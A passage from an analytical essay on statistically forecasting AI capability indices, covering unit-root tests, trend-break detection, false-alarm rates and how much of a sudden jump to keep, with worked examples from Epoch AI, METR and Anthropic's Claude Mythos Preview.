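although the true value is 1. For 100 changes this gives 0.93, slightly above the median of 0.91 in the simulation that Campbell and Mankiw cite. For 17 changes, as in a frontier series of 18 models, it gives 0.61, and for seven changes it gives 0.17. The worked series' estimate of 0.41 is thus higher than a pure random walk of the same length would usually produce. It looked like evidence of a fast return to trend, but a forecaster should not read it that way.

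Breaks in the trend cause a different error. Suppose a series returns quickly to its trend line, but the line bends upward at some date. A single straight line fitted to the whole record will be too low at both ends and too high in the middle. The series will then stay on one side of the fitted line for long stretches, as it would with a unit root. Perron showed in his 1989 paper that ignoring a break pushes estimated persistence towards 1, and that larger breaks have a stronger effect. This is why allowing for a single break changed the result for most of his series.

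In the KPSS calculation, the first point is well above the fitted line, the next five are below it and the last two are above it. Either a unit root or a trend that became steeper in 2024 could produce this pattern. In the Dickey–Fuller regression, the same bend had the opposite effect to the one Perron described. The regression fitted the flat start as a large deviation that faded, so it estimated low persistence. An early bend in a very short record can therefore distort the persistence estimate in either direction.

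Perron's remedy was to add terms for the break to the regression and use new critical values, which are further from zero. This works if the date of the break is known in advance. If the forecaster picks the date by looking at the data, the critical values must be even further from zero. The worked series is too short for either version. With terms for a shift in level and a change in slope, the forecaster would have to estimate five coefficients from seven changes.

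### Choosing a model for its forecasts

Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, asked a more practical question. They wanted to know if a unit-root test picks the model that forecasts better, whether or not that model is true. They compared three strategies:

- Always difference: model the changes in the series, which means using a random walk with drift.
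- Never difference: fit a trend line and estimate ρ along with it.
- Pretest: run the Dickey–Fuller test at the 5% level, use the trend model if the test rejects a unit root, and use the random walk if it does not.

They generated artificial series from the trend model with ρ set to 0.5, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 or 1, taking the growth rate and the size of the shocks from quarterly US GNP. The samples ran from 25 to 1,000 observations and the lead times from 1 to 100 periods. For each value of ρ, they ran 20,000 trials and compared the average squared forecast errors of the three strategies. The choice of GNP should not limit the results much, because each model estimates its own growth rate, so a steeper trend or different units would leave the ratios between the errors unchanged.

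| True ρ | Always or never difference? | Pretest or never difference? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Differencing is better throughout, most of all with small samples and long lead times. | Pretesting is better throughout. |
| 0.99 | Differencing is better up to about 600 observations. | Pretesting is better in small and moderate samples. |
| 0.97 | The trend model is better over much of the range, but differencing is far better with small samples and long lead times. | The result depends on sample size and lead time. |
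| 0.9 | As for 0.97, but differencing helps only in smaller samples. | The result depends on sample size and lead time. |
| 0.5 | The trend model is better throughout. | The two are about equal. |

Pretesting did at least as well as differencing every series for almost all sample sizes and lead times, because it rejects the random walk only when the evidence against it is strong. If the true ρ is close to 1, the test rarely rejects, and the forecaster uses the random walk, which forecasts well in that case. If ρ is far below 1 and the sample is large enough, the test usually rejects, and the forecaster uses the better trend model. Pretesting did worse than the trend model mainly in small or moderate samples with ρ at 0.9 or 0.97, where the trend model would have forecast well but the test was too weak to select it.

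On a short series, the true model often forecasts worse than a false one. When ρ is 0.97 and the sample is small, a random walk has much smaller errors at long lead times than the trend model, even though the trend model is true. To use the trend model, the forecaster has to estimate ρ. The estimate is usually too low, so the forecast returns to the trend line too fast, and the error grows with the lead time. Sometimes the estimate is above 1, and the forecast then heads towards minus infinity. The random walk avoids both problems by fixing ρ at 1. Diebold and Kilian compare this to insurance, because it loses some accuracy when ρ is low but protects against large errors when the sample is small and ρ is close to 1.

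They also tried replacing only the runaway forecasts with random-walk forecasts. This made the trend model much more accurate in small samples but did not change their main conclusions. This replacement is a sensible rule for any forecaster who uses an estimated ρ.

The accuracy lost by differencing is easiest to see in large samples. For ρ = 0.9 and long lead times, the random walk's average squared error was about twice that of the trend model. The trend model's error at those lead times is just the future deviation from the trend line. The random walk also carries today's deviation forward, so its error is the difference between two deviations, which has twice the variance.

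These results count against Christiano and Eichenbaum's "maybe not" for forecasting, since the choice of model clearly affects the errors. But more powerful tests might not improve forecasts, because, as Diebold and Kilian point out, they would reject the random walk more often, including in cases where it forecasts better. Diebold and Kilian also expected little from tests that take the trend-stationary model as the null hypothesis, such as KPSS. They cite work by Caner and Kilian showing that in finite samples these tests can reject far more often or far less often than the stated 5%, and that the usual corrections do not solve this.

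### The cost of choosing wrongly

Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, derived formulas for the cost of using the wrong model. Their trend line has no persistence at all (ρ = 0), which makes it the same as the one Farmer and Lafond used. With 20 observations, their approximate formulas give these ratios of average squared error, where 1 would mean that the wrong model does as well as the right one:

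| Lead time in periods | Random walk used when the trend line is true | Trend line used when the random walk is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

At a lead time of one period, wrongly using the trend line increases forecast error much more than wrongly using the random walk. The trend-line forecast doesn't start from the latest value, which in a random walk can be far from the line. This may be part of the reason the random walk did best at short lead times in Farmer and Lafond's technology data. At ten periods, wrongly using the random walk increases the error more. Its growth estimate depends on only the first and last values of the series, and any error in that estimate has a larger effect on the forecast as the lead time grows.

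The reversal seems to contradict Diebold and Kilian, who found that differencing helped most at long lead times in small samples. But Clements and Hendry set ρ to zero, whereas Diebold and Kilian had to estimate it. The trend model does well at long lead times if the forecaster knows that deviations fade at once, but nobody knows this with a short AI series.

Using the wrong model also makes estimates look more or less accurate than they are. In simulations with 100 observations, Clements and Hendry fitted a trend line to random walks and found that the true uncertainty in the growth rate was about 12 times the regression's standard error. When they fitted a random walk to trend-stationary data, the standard error was about 10 times too large. This is another reason to prefer the random walk if a forecaster wants to avoid false confidence.

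*Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) gives evidence against imposing unit roots. In its simulations, leaving out a unit root that was present had little effect on accuracy, but imposing too many badly damaged long-range forecasts. In its tests on six economic series from Taiwan, imposing a unit root improved some forecasts and made others worse. Its theory also shows that imposing a correct unit root can improve forecasts one period ahead only a little. In the simplest case, with no trend, estimating ρ when it is really 1 adds about 2/n of the shock variance to the squared error, or 10% with 20 observations. The case for imposing a unit root is therefore strongest when the sample is small and the forecaster must also estimate a trend.

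### What to do with an AI series

Many AI series, like many of Farmer and Lafond's technology series, are shorter than the smallest sample in Diebold and Kilian's simulation. Even the merged frontier series from Epoch AI's data has fewer than 25 points.

With fewer than 25 observations, the pretest will seldom reject a unit root, so using it is almost the same as always choosing the random walk. That is a good default if persistence is high. But the test would also seldom reject if half of every deviation from trend disappeared within six months, and in that case the trend model forecast better at every sample size Diebold and Kilian tried. Averaging the two models' forecasts avoids relying entirely on such a weak test.

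For the worked series, the pretest selects the random walk with drift. The average step is 5.9 points per half-year, so the forecast for September 2027 is 178.8. The estimated trend model, in which shocks fade, gives a higher forecast of 182.7 because its fitted line is steeper. It treats the flat start as a result of GPT-4's unusual lead, whereas in the random walk the flat start is included in the average growth. The gap of about four points comes from the estimate of the growth rate, which neither test examines, and has little to do with whether the latest jump will last.

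Diebold and Kilian also suggest correcting the trend model's estimate of ρ for bias before forecasting. They suspect that much of the benefit of wrongly imposing a unit root comes from removing this bias. For the worked series, the correction would probably raise the estimate from 0.41 to 1, because a true random walk would usually give an estimate below 0.41. The corrected trend model would then be a random walk too.

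None of the artificial series in Diebold and Kilian's simulation had a break in its trend, and neither of the two competing models allowed for one. They left trend breaks for later work, but note that a trend line with a bend may forecast better than a straight one. This limit matters a great deal for AI progress. If the growth rate of the ECI changed when reasoning models arrived in 2024, the random walk's average step combines a slow period with a fast one, and its forecast of 178.8 is probably too low.

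## Testing whether the rate of progress has changed

If the ECI began to grow faster in 2024, the error in the random walk forecast increases with the lead time. An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how much a wrong growth rate can matter. At a doubling time of 218 days, going from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes to one working month would take about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years to that, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

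To test for a change in the rate, a forecaster can fit a trend line with a bend and check whether it fits much better than a straight one. In the worked series, the bent line does fit much better, but the slow rate before the bend depends almost entirely on GPT-4's score. Longer records also show signs of faster growth since 2024, though analysts disagree on how large the increase is and when it began.

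### Fitting a line with a bend

Two joined lines are the broken trend line with its level shift set to zero:

y_t = a + bt + c × max(t − T, 0) + x_t

The rate of growth is b before the break date T and b + c after it. If T is known, this is an ordinary regression. If not, the forecaster has to search for it:

1. Pick a candidate break date.
2. Fit the two joined lines by least squares and record the sum of squared errors.
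3. Repeat for every other candidate date and keep the one with the smallest error.
4. Compare the result with a single straight line, using a penalty for the extra parameters.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) provides such a penalty:

BIC = n × ln(SSE/n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of observations, SSE is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. The joined lines have four: an intercept, two slopes and the break date. The date counts because the forecaster used the data to choose it, which improved the fit, even though it is not a coefficient in the final regression. With eight observations, each parameter adds 2.1 to the BIC.

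The worked series gives these results for a break at each of its inner dates:

| Break date | Points a year before | Points a year after | Squared error | BIC advantage over one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 12.5 | 12.5 | 86.7 | – |
| September 2023 | −6.6 | 14.2 | 23.8 | 6.2 |
| March 2024 | 1.8 | 15.6 | 4.2 | 20.0 |
| September 2024 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 27.2 | 5.1 |
| March 2025 | 9.0 | 17.6 | 39.1 | 2.2 |
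| September 2025 | 10.4 | 19.5 | 51.1 | 0.1 |
| March 2026 | 11.5 | 23.7 | 64.9 | −1.8 |

March 2024 is clearly the best date for the break. The BIC difference is 20, and statisticians usually treat anything above 10 as very strong evidence. If the break can also fall between readings, the best date moves to early February 2024, but the squared error drops only slightly further, to 3.8.

A level shift fits much worse. The largest step in the series came in September 2024, with o1-mini. A line that jumps at that date and keeps the same slope has a squared error of 86.2, only slightly better than a line with no break.

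The broken line gives a forecast of 181.9 for September 2027, about three points above the random walk. By September 2031 the gap grows to more than 18 points, with the broken line at 244 and the random walk at 226.

### Why a searched date needs a stricter test

The traditional test for a break is the Chow test. Its F-statistic measures how much allowing for a break reduces the squared error, relative to the error that remains. For the worked series with a break at March 2024, F is 97, and the ordinary 5% critical value is 6.6.

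That critical value is valid only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. When there is no break, F exceeds it 5% of the time at any one date, but the largest F from many dates exceeds it more often. The usual theory behind the critical values also does not apply to such a search, because the break date has no meaning if there is no break.

*Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) derives the distribution of the largest test statistic across candidate break dates when there is no break. The method leaves out dates near the ends of the series, often 15% at each end, because a line fitted to very few points can have almost any slope. In large samples with one coefficient that may change, the 5% critical value rises from 3.84 for a known break date to about 8.7. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple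 Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extends the approach to several breaks at unknown dates.

The standard tables for the largest F statistic across possible break dates assume large samples and do not apply directly to the slope of a time trend. With a short series, a forecaster can instead simulate the critical value by generating thousands of series from the straight-line model, running the same search on each and recording the largest F. The largest F from the real data is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the simulated values.

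Searching for the break date also makes the new growth rate less certain. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge research experiments, tries every release date with at least three models on each side as the break. F for one of its measures, the compute multiplier, is largest at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The measure doubled every 14.0 months before that date and has doubled every 3.0 months since. With the break date fixed, the 95% interval for the new doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months. Choosing the date again in each resampled dataset widens the interval by about a third, to 1.7 to 5.0 months.

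The search alone does not explain the break in the worked series. If the rate of progress had not changed, the chance of an F of at least 97 at one fixed date would be about 0.0002. Multiplying by the six dates tried gives an upper limit of about 0.001 on the chance of a value that large at any of them.

That calculation and the BIC both assume that deviations from the line are independent. In a random walk they are not, and a long drift can look like a bend. A forecaster can allow for this by testing the steps instead of the levels. The average step in the worked series was 0.55 points in the first two half-years and 8.0 in the last five. A random walk whose drift changes in March 2024 has a BIC about 12 lower than one with constant drift. The t-statistic for the difference is 6.7, and the chance of one that large under constant drift is below 0.01, even after multiplying by six for the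 possible break dates. The evidence for a break is therefore weaker if shocks last, but still strong by these measures.

### How much depends on GPT-4

The worked series has only three values up to the break, and the second just repeats the first, GPT-4's score. The rate of 1.8 points a year therefore depends on the small difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Dropping the repeated value hardly changes the fit (1.6 points a year before the break and 15.5 after, with a BIC advantage of 18), but the first line then passes exactly through GPT-4's score, and there is no data left to check it against.

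The BIC can also penalize extra parameters too little with so few observations. The corrected Akaike criterion (AICc) has a similar formula but a much larger penalty in small samples. It is 31.1 for the straight line and 34.9 for the joined lines, so the straight line is better by this measure. If the forecaster forgets to count the break date as a parameter, the value for the joined lines falls to 16.3 and they appear far better. When two standard criteria disagree like this, the forecaster needs evidence from outside the series to settle the question.

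The numbers are sensitive to two other changes. Starting the series in September 2023 reduces the BIC advantage from 20 to 9. If the records are also read on the first of the month, which leaves out o1-mini, the advantage falls below 4.

A longer series would help most. Epoch AI has also estimated scores for older models, including 118.6 for GPT-3.5, released in March 2022. Using that score for both March and September 2022 extends the series to ten values. The best break date is still March 2024, and the BIC is still about 18 lower with the break. But the estimated rate before the break rises from 1.8 to 4.8 points a year, which reduces the estimated speed-up from about ninefold to about threefold. The estimate changes because the shorter series begins with GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead when it came out, and so includes the long wait that followed but omits the large gain over GPT-3.5.

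Error in GPT-4's score probably doesn't explain the bend. For growth to have been 15.6 points a year since March 2023, GPT-4's true score would have to be about 112. That is below the 90% interval in Epoch AI's earlier edition, which ran from 114.6 to 132.7, and the lower end has risen to 120.8 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

### Evidence that growth sped up in 2024

Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility that progress had sped up in March 2025, when they noticed that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above METR's long-run trend. They had only six models from 2024 and 2025 and called the gap "difficult to distinguish from noise", although it remained when they changed their scoring method. Their central estimate for when a system would reach a one-month horizon was late 2029 on the long-run trend, while the 2024–2025 trend put half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028. METR's later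 estimates, which include more models, also show faster growth since 2024.

A 2026 reanalysis of METR's record-setting models tested how precisely the data determine the break date by leaving out a random fifth of the models and searching for the break again, thousands of times. The median break date was 2024.31, or late April 2024. Half of the dates fell between 2024.14 and 2024.35, but the 5th percentile was 2023.00, more than a year before the median, and the 95th was 2024.36. Some early models evidently influence the date strongly.

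These percentiles probably make the date look too certain. Any two of the reduced datasets share most of their models, so their results are similar. For a simple average, repeatedly leaving out a random fifth of the data gives a spread only half as large as the true sampling error. The method also does not account for errors in METR's tasks that affect every model.

Epoch AI also dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, and estimates that growth then sped up by about 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The earlier rate is much higher than in the worked series because Epoch extended its data back to December 2021, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. In METR's time horizons, Epoch found a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024. The dates from the two analyses of METR's data therefore differ by about half a year.

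Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to the scores of frontier models in their own version of the index. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year (roughly 8 ECI points) before April 2024 and 0.689 units a year (roughly 16 points) after, which they report as a speed-up of 1.95 times. They required a ratio of at least 2 to call a change an acceleration, so the 2024 change narrowly missed the threshold. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to the middle of 2024.

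The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ho and colleagues and Epoch use largely the same benchmark data, and METR tests many of the same models. Still, two different measures of capability show a speed-up of between 1.4 and 2 times, though this is much smaller than the ninefold change in the worked series. A forecaster should take the new rate from the worked series more seriously than the old one.

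### How often a detected break is false

Ho and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data, where they knew whether a break had occurred. In a typical setup, they simulated 30 benchmarks and 600 models released between 2020 and 2030. Capability grew steadily until the start of 2027, when the rate doubled. The benchmarks became harder at a constant rate throughout. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores below 5% or above 95%.

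They then estimated every model's capability from the scores alone, fitted two joined lines to the estimates for frontier models, and searched for the date when the slope changed. They counted the change as an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes exceeded a threshold.

When all models sped up and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, a fourfold speed-up took only slightly less time to detect than a doubling.

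In artificial data with no change in the rate of progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues call the method fairly ad hoc and recommend it for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a detected break is real:

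chance of a real break = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that, before looking at the data, there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress doubled in the past year. Suppose also that the method detects 90% of real doublings and raises a false alarm in 38% of cases without one. In 1,000 such cases, it would detect 180 of the 200 real doublings and raise 304 false alarms in the other 800 cases. Only 180 of the 484 alarms, or 37%, would be real.

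| Prior | False-alarm rate 14% | False-alarm rate 38% | False-alarm rate 54% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 20% | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

An alarm raises the probability of a real doubling from 20% to 37%, so the break is still more likely false than real. Even a test that detected every real doubling would raise this only to 40%, so reducing false alarms would help a forecaster far more. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since under the same assumptions it lowers the probability from 20% to about 4%.

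For a series of eight points, the false-alarm rate could well be higher than 38%, because the artificial data were much richer. The rate is probably lower for the 2024 break, because more than two years of later scores have followed the faster line, whereas an alarm two or three months after a break rests on only a few models. The table is therefore a better guide to a newly announced break than to the one in 2024.

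### What could have caused the change

A faster rate can last only if its cause does. An apparent speedup may also be a measurement error, with no real change in progress. This could affect METR's time horizons, because Nguyen and Fithian estimate that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023 and o1's was 39 minutes in December 2024, so the best models moved through this range just when growth seemed to speed up. If this fully explained the speedup, measured growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes, but it stayed fast up to horizons of several hours.

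The ECI could also mislead if companies train their models for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers report with estimates from benchmarks they do not. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. Benchmark-specific training is therefore unlikely to explain two years of faster growth. However, both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, so the speed-up may be real but narrower than a general index suggests.

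Reasoning models are the most common explanation for the break, and they could have caused it even though the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the usual estimate of its date. A trend made of joined lines cannot jump, so it represents a jump followed by faster growth as an earlier bend. In Epoch's September 2026 data, for example, the line for reasoning models starts about five points above the line for other models and rises by 14 points a year instead of 6. Extended backwards, the two lines meet early in 2024, before any reasoning model existed.

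The same data contain better evidence that reasoning was not the only cause. The record among non-reasoning models rose by just 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points over the following year, up to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's early lead explains part of this difference, but other models were also improving quickly.

Reasoning could have a lasting or a temporary effect on growth. In Epoch AI's comparison of trend curves, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures, which suggests that the faster rate will continue for as long as reasoning models keep improving in the same way. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) models progress as the sum of two S-shaped curves, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning. Each rises quickly and then levels off, so progress stalls unless another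 breakthrough of similar size arrives. This model fitted past time horizons better than an exponential version, but the comparison included few models and scored the curves on the same data used to fit them. The paper predicted a plateau in the near future. Since its publication, the ECI record has risen from 156.2 to 167.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers train it on the results, may also explain the speed-up. It became more important over the same months in which models began to reason at length and use more computing power when answering, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and the three measures on which Epoch found a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no speed-up. That benchmark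 allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The lack of a speed-up fits this explanation, but the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule one out.

Kwa and colleagues thought that training models to act over many steps could raise the growth rate permanently or give a one-time boost while the easy gains last. They considered a permanent increase more likely. The argument for a temporary boost is that developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly only while it was a small part of the total. If it started at 5% of training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total grew fourfold, it would take up the entire budget after a little over three years and could then grow no faster than the total. Such a boost would look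 like a slope change for years before it faded.

Growth could also speed up again if AI systems take over more of the research. METR assessed how far this had happened at Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated, according to a summary by Globaia, that progress there had about doubled. The estimate depends on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal, and does not come from a break in a trend line.

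## Forecasting when the jump is the latest observation

Most of the evidence for faster progress since 2024 comes from models that came out after the change and stayed close to the new trend line. When the jump is the latest observation, there are no later models to check. A forecaster can't tell from one new score how much of the jump will last, so the forecast depends heavily on their prior beliefs about errors, lasting shifts and changes of pace.

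### Why one point fits every explanation

*Forecasting Time Series with Outliers* (Chen and Liu, 1993) describes four kinds of unusual observation. An additive outlier affects a single observation, as a scoring error would. A temporary change fades, with its effect multiplied each period by a constant that analysts often set to 0.7. A level shift persists at its full size. An innovational outlier is a large shock that then behaves like any other shock in the model, so it fades in a trend-stationary model and lasts in a random walk. A forecaster of AI progress has to add a fifth kind, a change in the trend's slope.

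Suppose a new score is 5.8 points above the forecast. The table shows how far above the old trend later scores would be if the slope changed just after the previous observation.

| Type of jump | At the jump | One period later | Two periods later | Four periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 5.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary change (factor 0.7) | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Level shift | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
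| Slope change | 5.8 | 11.6 | 17.4 | 29.0 |

All four rows have the same value at the jump. Each explanation needs one extra parameter and fits the last point exactly, so the squared errors and the BIC are identical. By Bayes' rule, data that are equally likely under two explanations do not change the odds between them.

The size of a jump can give a forecaster some help in judging its type. A forecaster who knows that measurement errors rarely exceed three points can nearly rule out an additive outlier of 5.8. But that knowledge comes from outside the series, and it does not help to distinguish a level shift from a slope change. Chen and Liu likewise found that statistical procedures may be unable to identify the type of an outlier near the end of a series, and they saw this as a reason to combine forecasts with judgement.

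Past jumps in the ECI are little help in setting the prior odds, because they have turned out differently. GPT-4 scored 3.2 points above the line that Epoch AI later fitted to non-reasoning models, but that lead had disappeared by the next record, almost a year later, which was 2.7 points below the line. The jump in September 2024 was the start of a faster trend. o1-mini scored 4.0 points above the same line that month, and o1 scored 8.4 points above it three months later.

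### Keeping part of the jump

A forecaster who cannot tell noise from a lasting shock can keep part of the surprise. The local-level model shows how much to keep. It assumes that each score is a true level plus noise, and that the level itself follows a random walk with drift:

y_t = m_t + v_t, with m_t = m_(t−1) + μ + w_t

Here m_t is the true level, v_t is noise that affects one observation only, and w_t is a lasting shock. The forecaster predicts the next level, compares the prediction with the new score, and moves the estimate of the level by a fraction k of the surprise. This fraction is called the gain, and it depends only on q, the variance of the lasting shocks divided by the variance of the noise:

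k = p/(1 + p), with p = (q + √(q² + 4q))/2

p is the forecaster's uncertainty about the level just before the new score arrives, measured as a variance relative to the noise. For a surprise of 5.8 points, the model gives these results:

| q | Gain k | Points kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 5.3 |

The part of the jump that the forecast keeps raises it by the same amount at every lead time. The formula for the gain assumes a long record. In a short record the level is less certain, so the gain is somewhat higher, especially when q is small.

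Without the drift, this is exponential smoothing, in which the forecast is an average of past values with weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step back in time. With q = 1, the latest score gets 62% of the weight, the one before it 24% and the one before that 9%. *Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighted Forecasts* (Muth, 1960) showed that these forecasts are the best possible for a random walk observed with noise. The model is equivalent to Campbell and Mankiw's example in which a fraction θ of each shock reverses in the next period, with k = 1 − θ.

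The difficulty is that a short series gives almost no information about q. Noise in one score raises one change and lowers the next, so the changes zigzag. In the model, the correlation between neighbouring changes is −1/(q + 2), which is −0.5 if there are no lasting shocks and close to zero if there is hardly any noise. A forecaster can measure this correlation and solve for q. The worked series gives very different answers depending on how the forecaster prepares it:

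| Version of the worked series | Correlation between neighbouring changes | Estimated q | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-month records, all seven changes | 0.23 | Infinite | 1 |
| Mid-month records, five changes since March 2024 | −0.23 | 2.4 | 0.76 |
| First-of-month records, five changes since March 2024 | −0.42 | 0.4 | 0.47 |

The first version gives a positive correlation because two slow half-years come before five fast ones. The model cannot produce a positive correlation, so the bend of 2024 makes the data look completely free of noise. The second result is hardly evidence of noise either, since five changes from a pure random walk would have an average correlation of about −0.2.

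In other short series the estimate of q is exactly zero, and a forecaster who accepts it will treat every jump as noise. If q is really 0.1, the true correlation is −0.48, and with seven changes the sampling error is about 0.3. Many sample correlations will therefore fall below −0.5, where the solution for q is negative and the forecaster has to set it to zero. *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component in the Local Level Model* (Shephard and Harvey, 1990) showed that maximum likelihood, a more sophisticated method, also often gives an estimate of exactly zero when q is small but positive.

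Published error bars are not enough to determine q. If the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as in the earlier example based on GPT-5.4 Pro, they alone would give the half-yearly changes a variance of 5.1. The five changes since March 2024 have a variance of 2.1. Much of the error is probably common to successive models and cancels in the changes, though five changes are a small sample. Calculating the forecast for several values of q is safer than trusting one estimate.

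The local-level model also keeps the same share of every surprise, large or small. This conflicts with Perron's view that most shocks fade and a rare few last. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a lasting shift with a standard deviation of 6 points occurs in 5% of periods. A surprise of 2 points is then almost certainly noise, and the forecaster should keep less than 0.1 points of it. A surprise of 5.8 points has a 94% chance of containing a lasting shift, and the forecaster should keep about 5.1 points. If scoring errors of the same size are as common as lasting shifts, that amount falls to 2.6 points. How much of a large jump to keep therefore depends mainly on how common large scoring errors are relative to large lasting shifts.

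### Correcting the intercept

Forecasters who use a fixed trend line can adjust for a jump by adding the latest residual to every forecast. Economists call this an intercept correction, and Clements and Hendry analysed it in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* (1996). The correction moves the line up or down so that it passes through the last observation, and leaves its slope unchanged.

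Suppose the level has shifted by d and the noise has a variance of σ². If the forecaster knows the old line exactly and adds a fraction c of the latest residual, the average squared error for the next observation is

(1 − c)²d² + (1 + c²)σ²

Without a correction (c = 0), the expected squared error is d² + σ². With a full correction (c = 1), it is 2σ², however large the shift was. Full correction is therefore better than none when the shift is larger than the standard deviation of the noise, but it doubles the expected squared error when there was no shift. The best fraction to correct is d²/(d² + σ²). The forecaster does not know d, so they have to replace d² with the variance expected of such shifts. The fraction then has the same form as the gain k, with p equal to that variance divided by σ².

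In the worked series, a straight line through all eight values gives 175.9 for September 2027. GPT-6 Astra's score is 3.6 points above the line, so adding this full residual raises the forecast to 179.5. This is still below the 181.9 from the line with a bend, because much of the residual comes from the straight line's slope being too low, which the correction leaves unchanged. By September 2031, the corrected line reaches 229, about 15 points below the bent line.

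Refitting a model after a jump can change the slope without the forecaster noticing. If the last of eight values is one point higher, the refitted straight-line forecast rises by 0.6 points for one year ahead and 1.25 points for five years ahead. In the random walk with drift, the jump raises both the starting level and the average step, so the forecasts rise by 1.3 and 2.4 points. In both models, part of the jump becomes a lasting increase in growth. To avoid this, a forecaster can estimate the growth rate from the data before the jump and then decide separately how much of the jump to keep.

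For the worked series, that means estimating growth up to March 2026 and comparing the result with Astra's score of 167. The forecasts below start from the March 2026 record.

| Growth estimated from | Points per half-year | Astra's surprise | September 2027 with k = 0.27 | With k = 0.62 | With k = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2026 | 5.35 | 3.75 | 175.0 | 176.3 | 177.4 |
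| March 2024 to March 2026 | 7.75 | 1.35 | 181.5 | 182.0 | 182.4 |

Changing the gain changes the forecast by at most 2.4 points, while changing the growth rate changes it by 5 to 6.5 points. Astra's score looks like a jump mainly if the forecaster includes the slow year after GPT-4.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to interpret a much larger surprise. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced an internal version of Epoch's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The company wanted to know whether AI systems had begun to speed up its own research dramatically.

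The AECI uses the same method as the public index but draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Most of these benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later, and that model's system card put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line through eight earlier record models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend.

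Anthropic fitted two joined lines to the scores of its record-setting models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Across three break dates, the ratio ranged from 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) to 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6 (15.7 to 67.4 points a year).

Most of this range follows from the arithmetic of a single high point. If a model is J points above a line with slope b, and the break is D years before it, the line from the break to that model has a slope ratio of

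1 + J/(bD)

With J = 5.8 and b = 13.6, the ratio is 3.6 for a break at Opus 4.6, two months before the latest observation, and 2.2 for a break at Opus 4.5, more than four months before it. A break a year before the latest observation would give 1.4. Anthropic's figures differ somewhat because it fitted the lines to all the points. A pure level shift, or even a scoring error, also gives a ratio above 1 at every break date, so these ratios cannot show that the rate of progress changed.

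Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a trend break when it was new. It found the size of the bend varied considerably with the data and method used, and said it did not know whether the new trend would continue.

### What persisted

The first evidence came from Opus 4.7, which was 1.0 point above the old AECI line. It did not affect the slope ratio, because Anthropic calculates the ratio only from record models and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. The same rule excluded the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. On a smaller set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic scored it at 155.5, compared with 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview.

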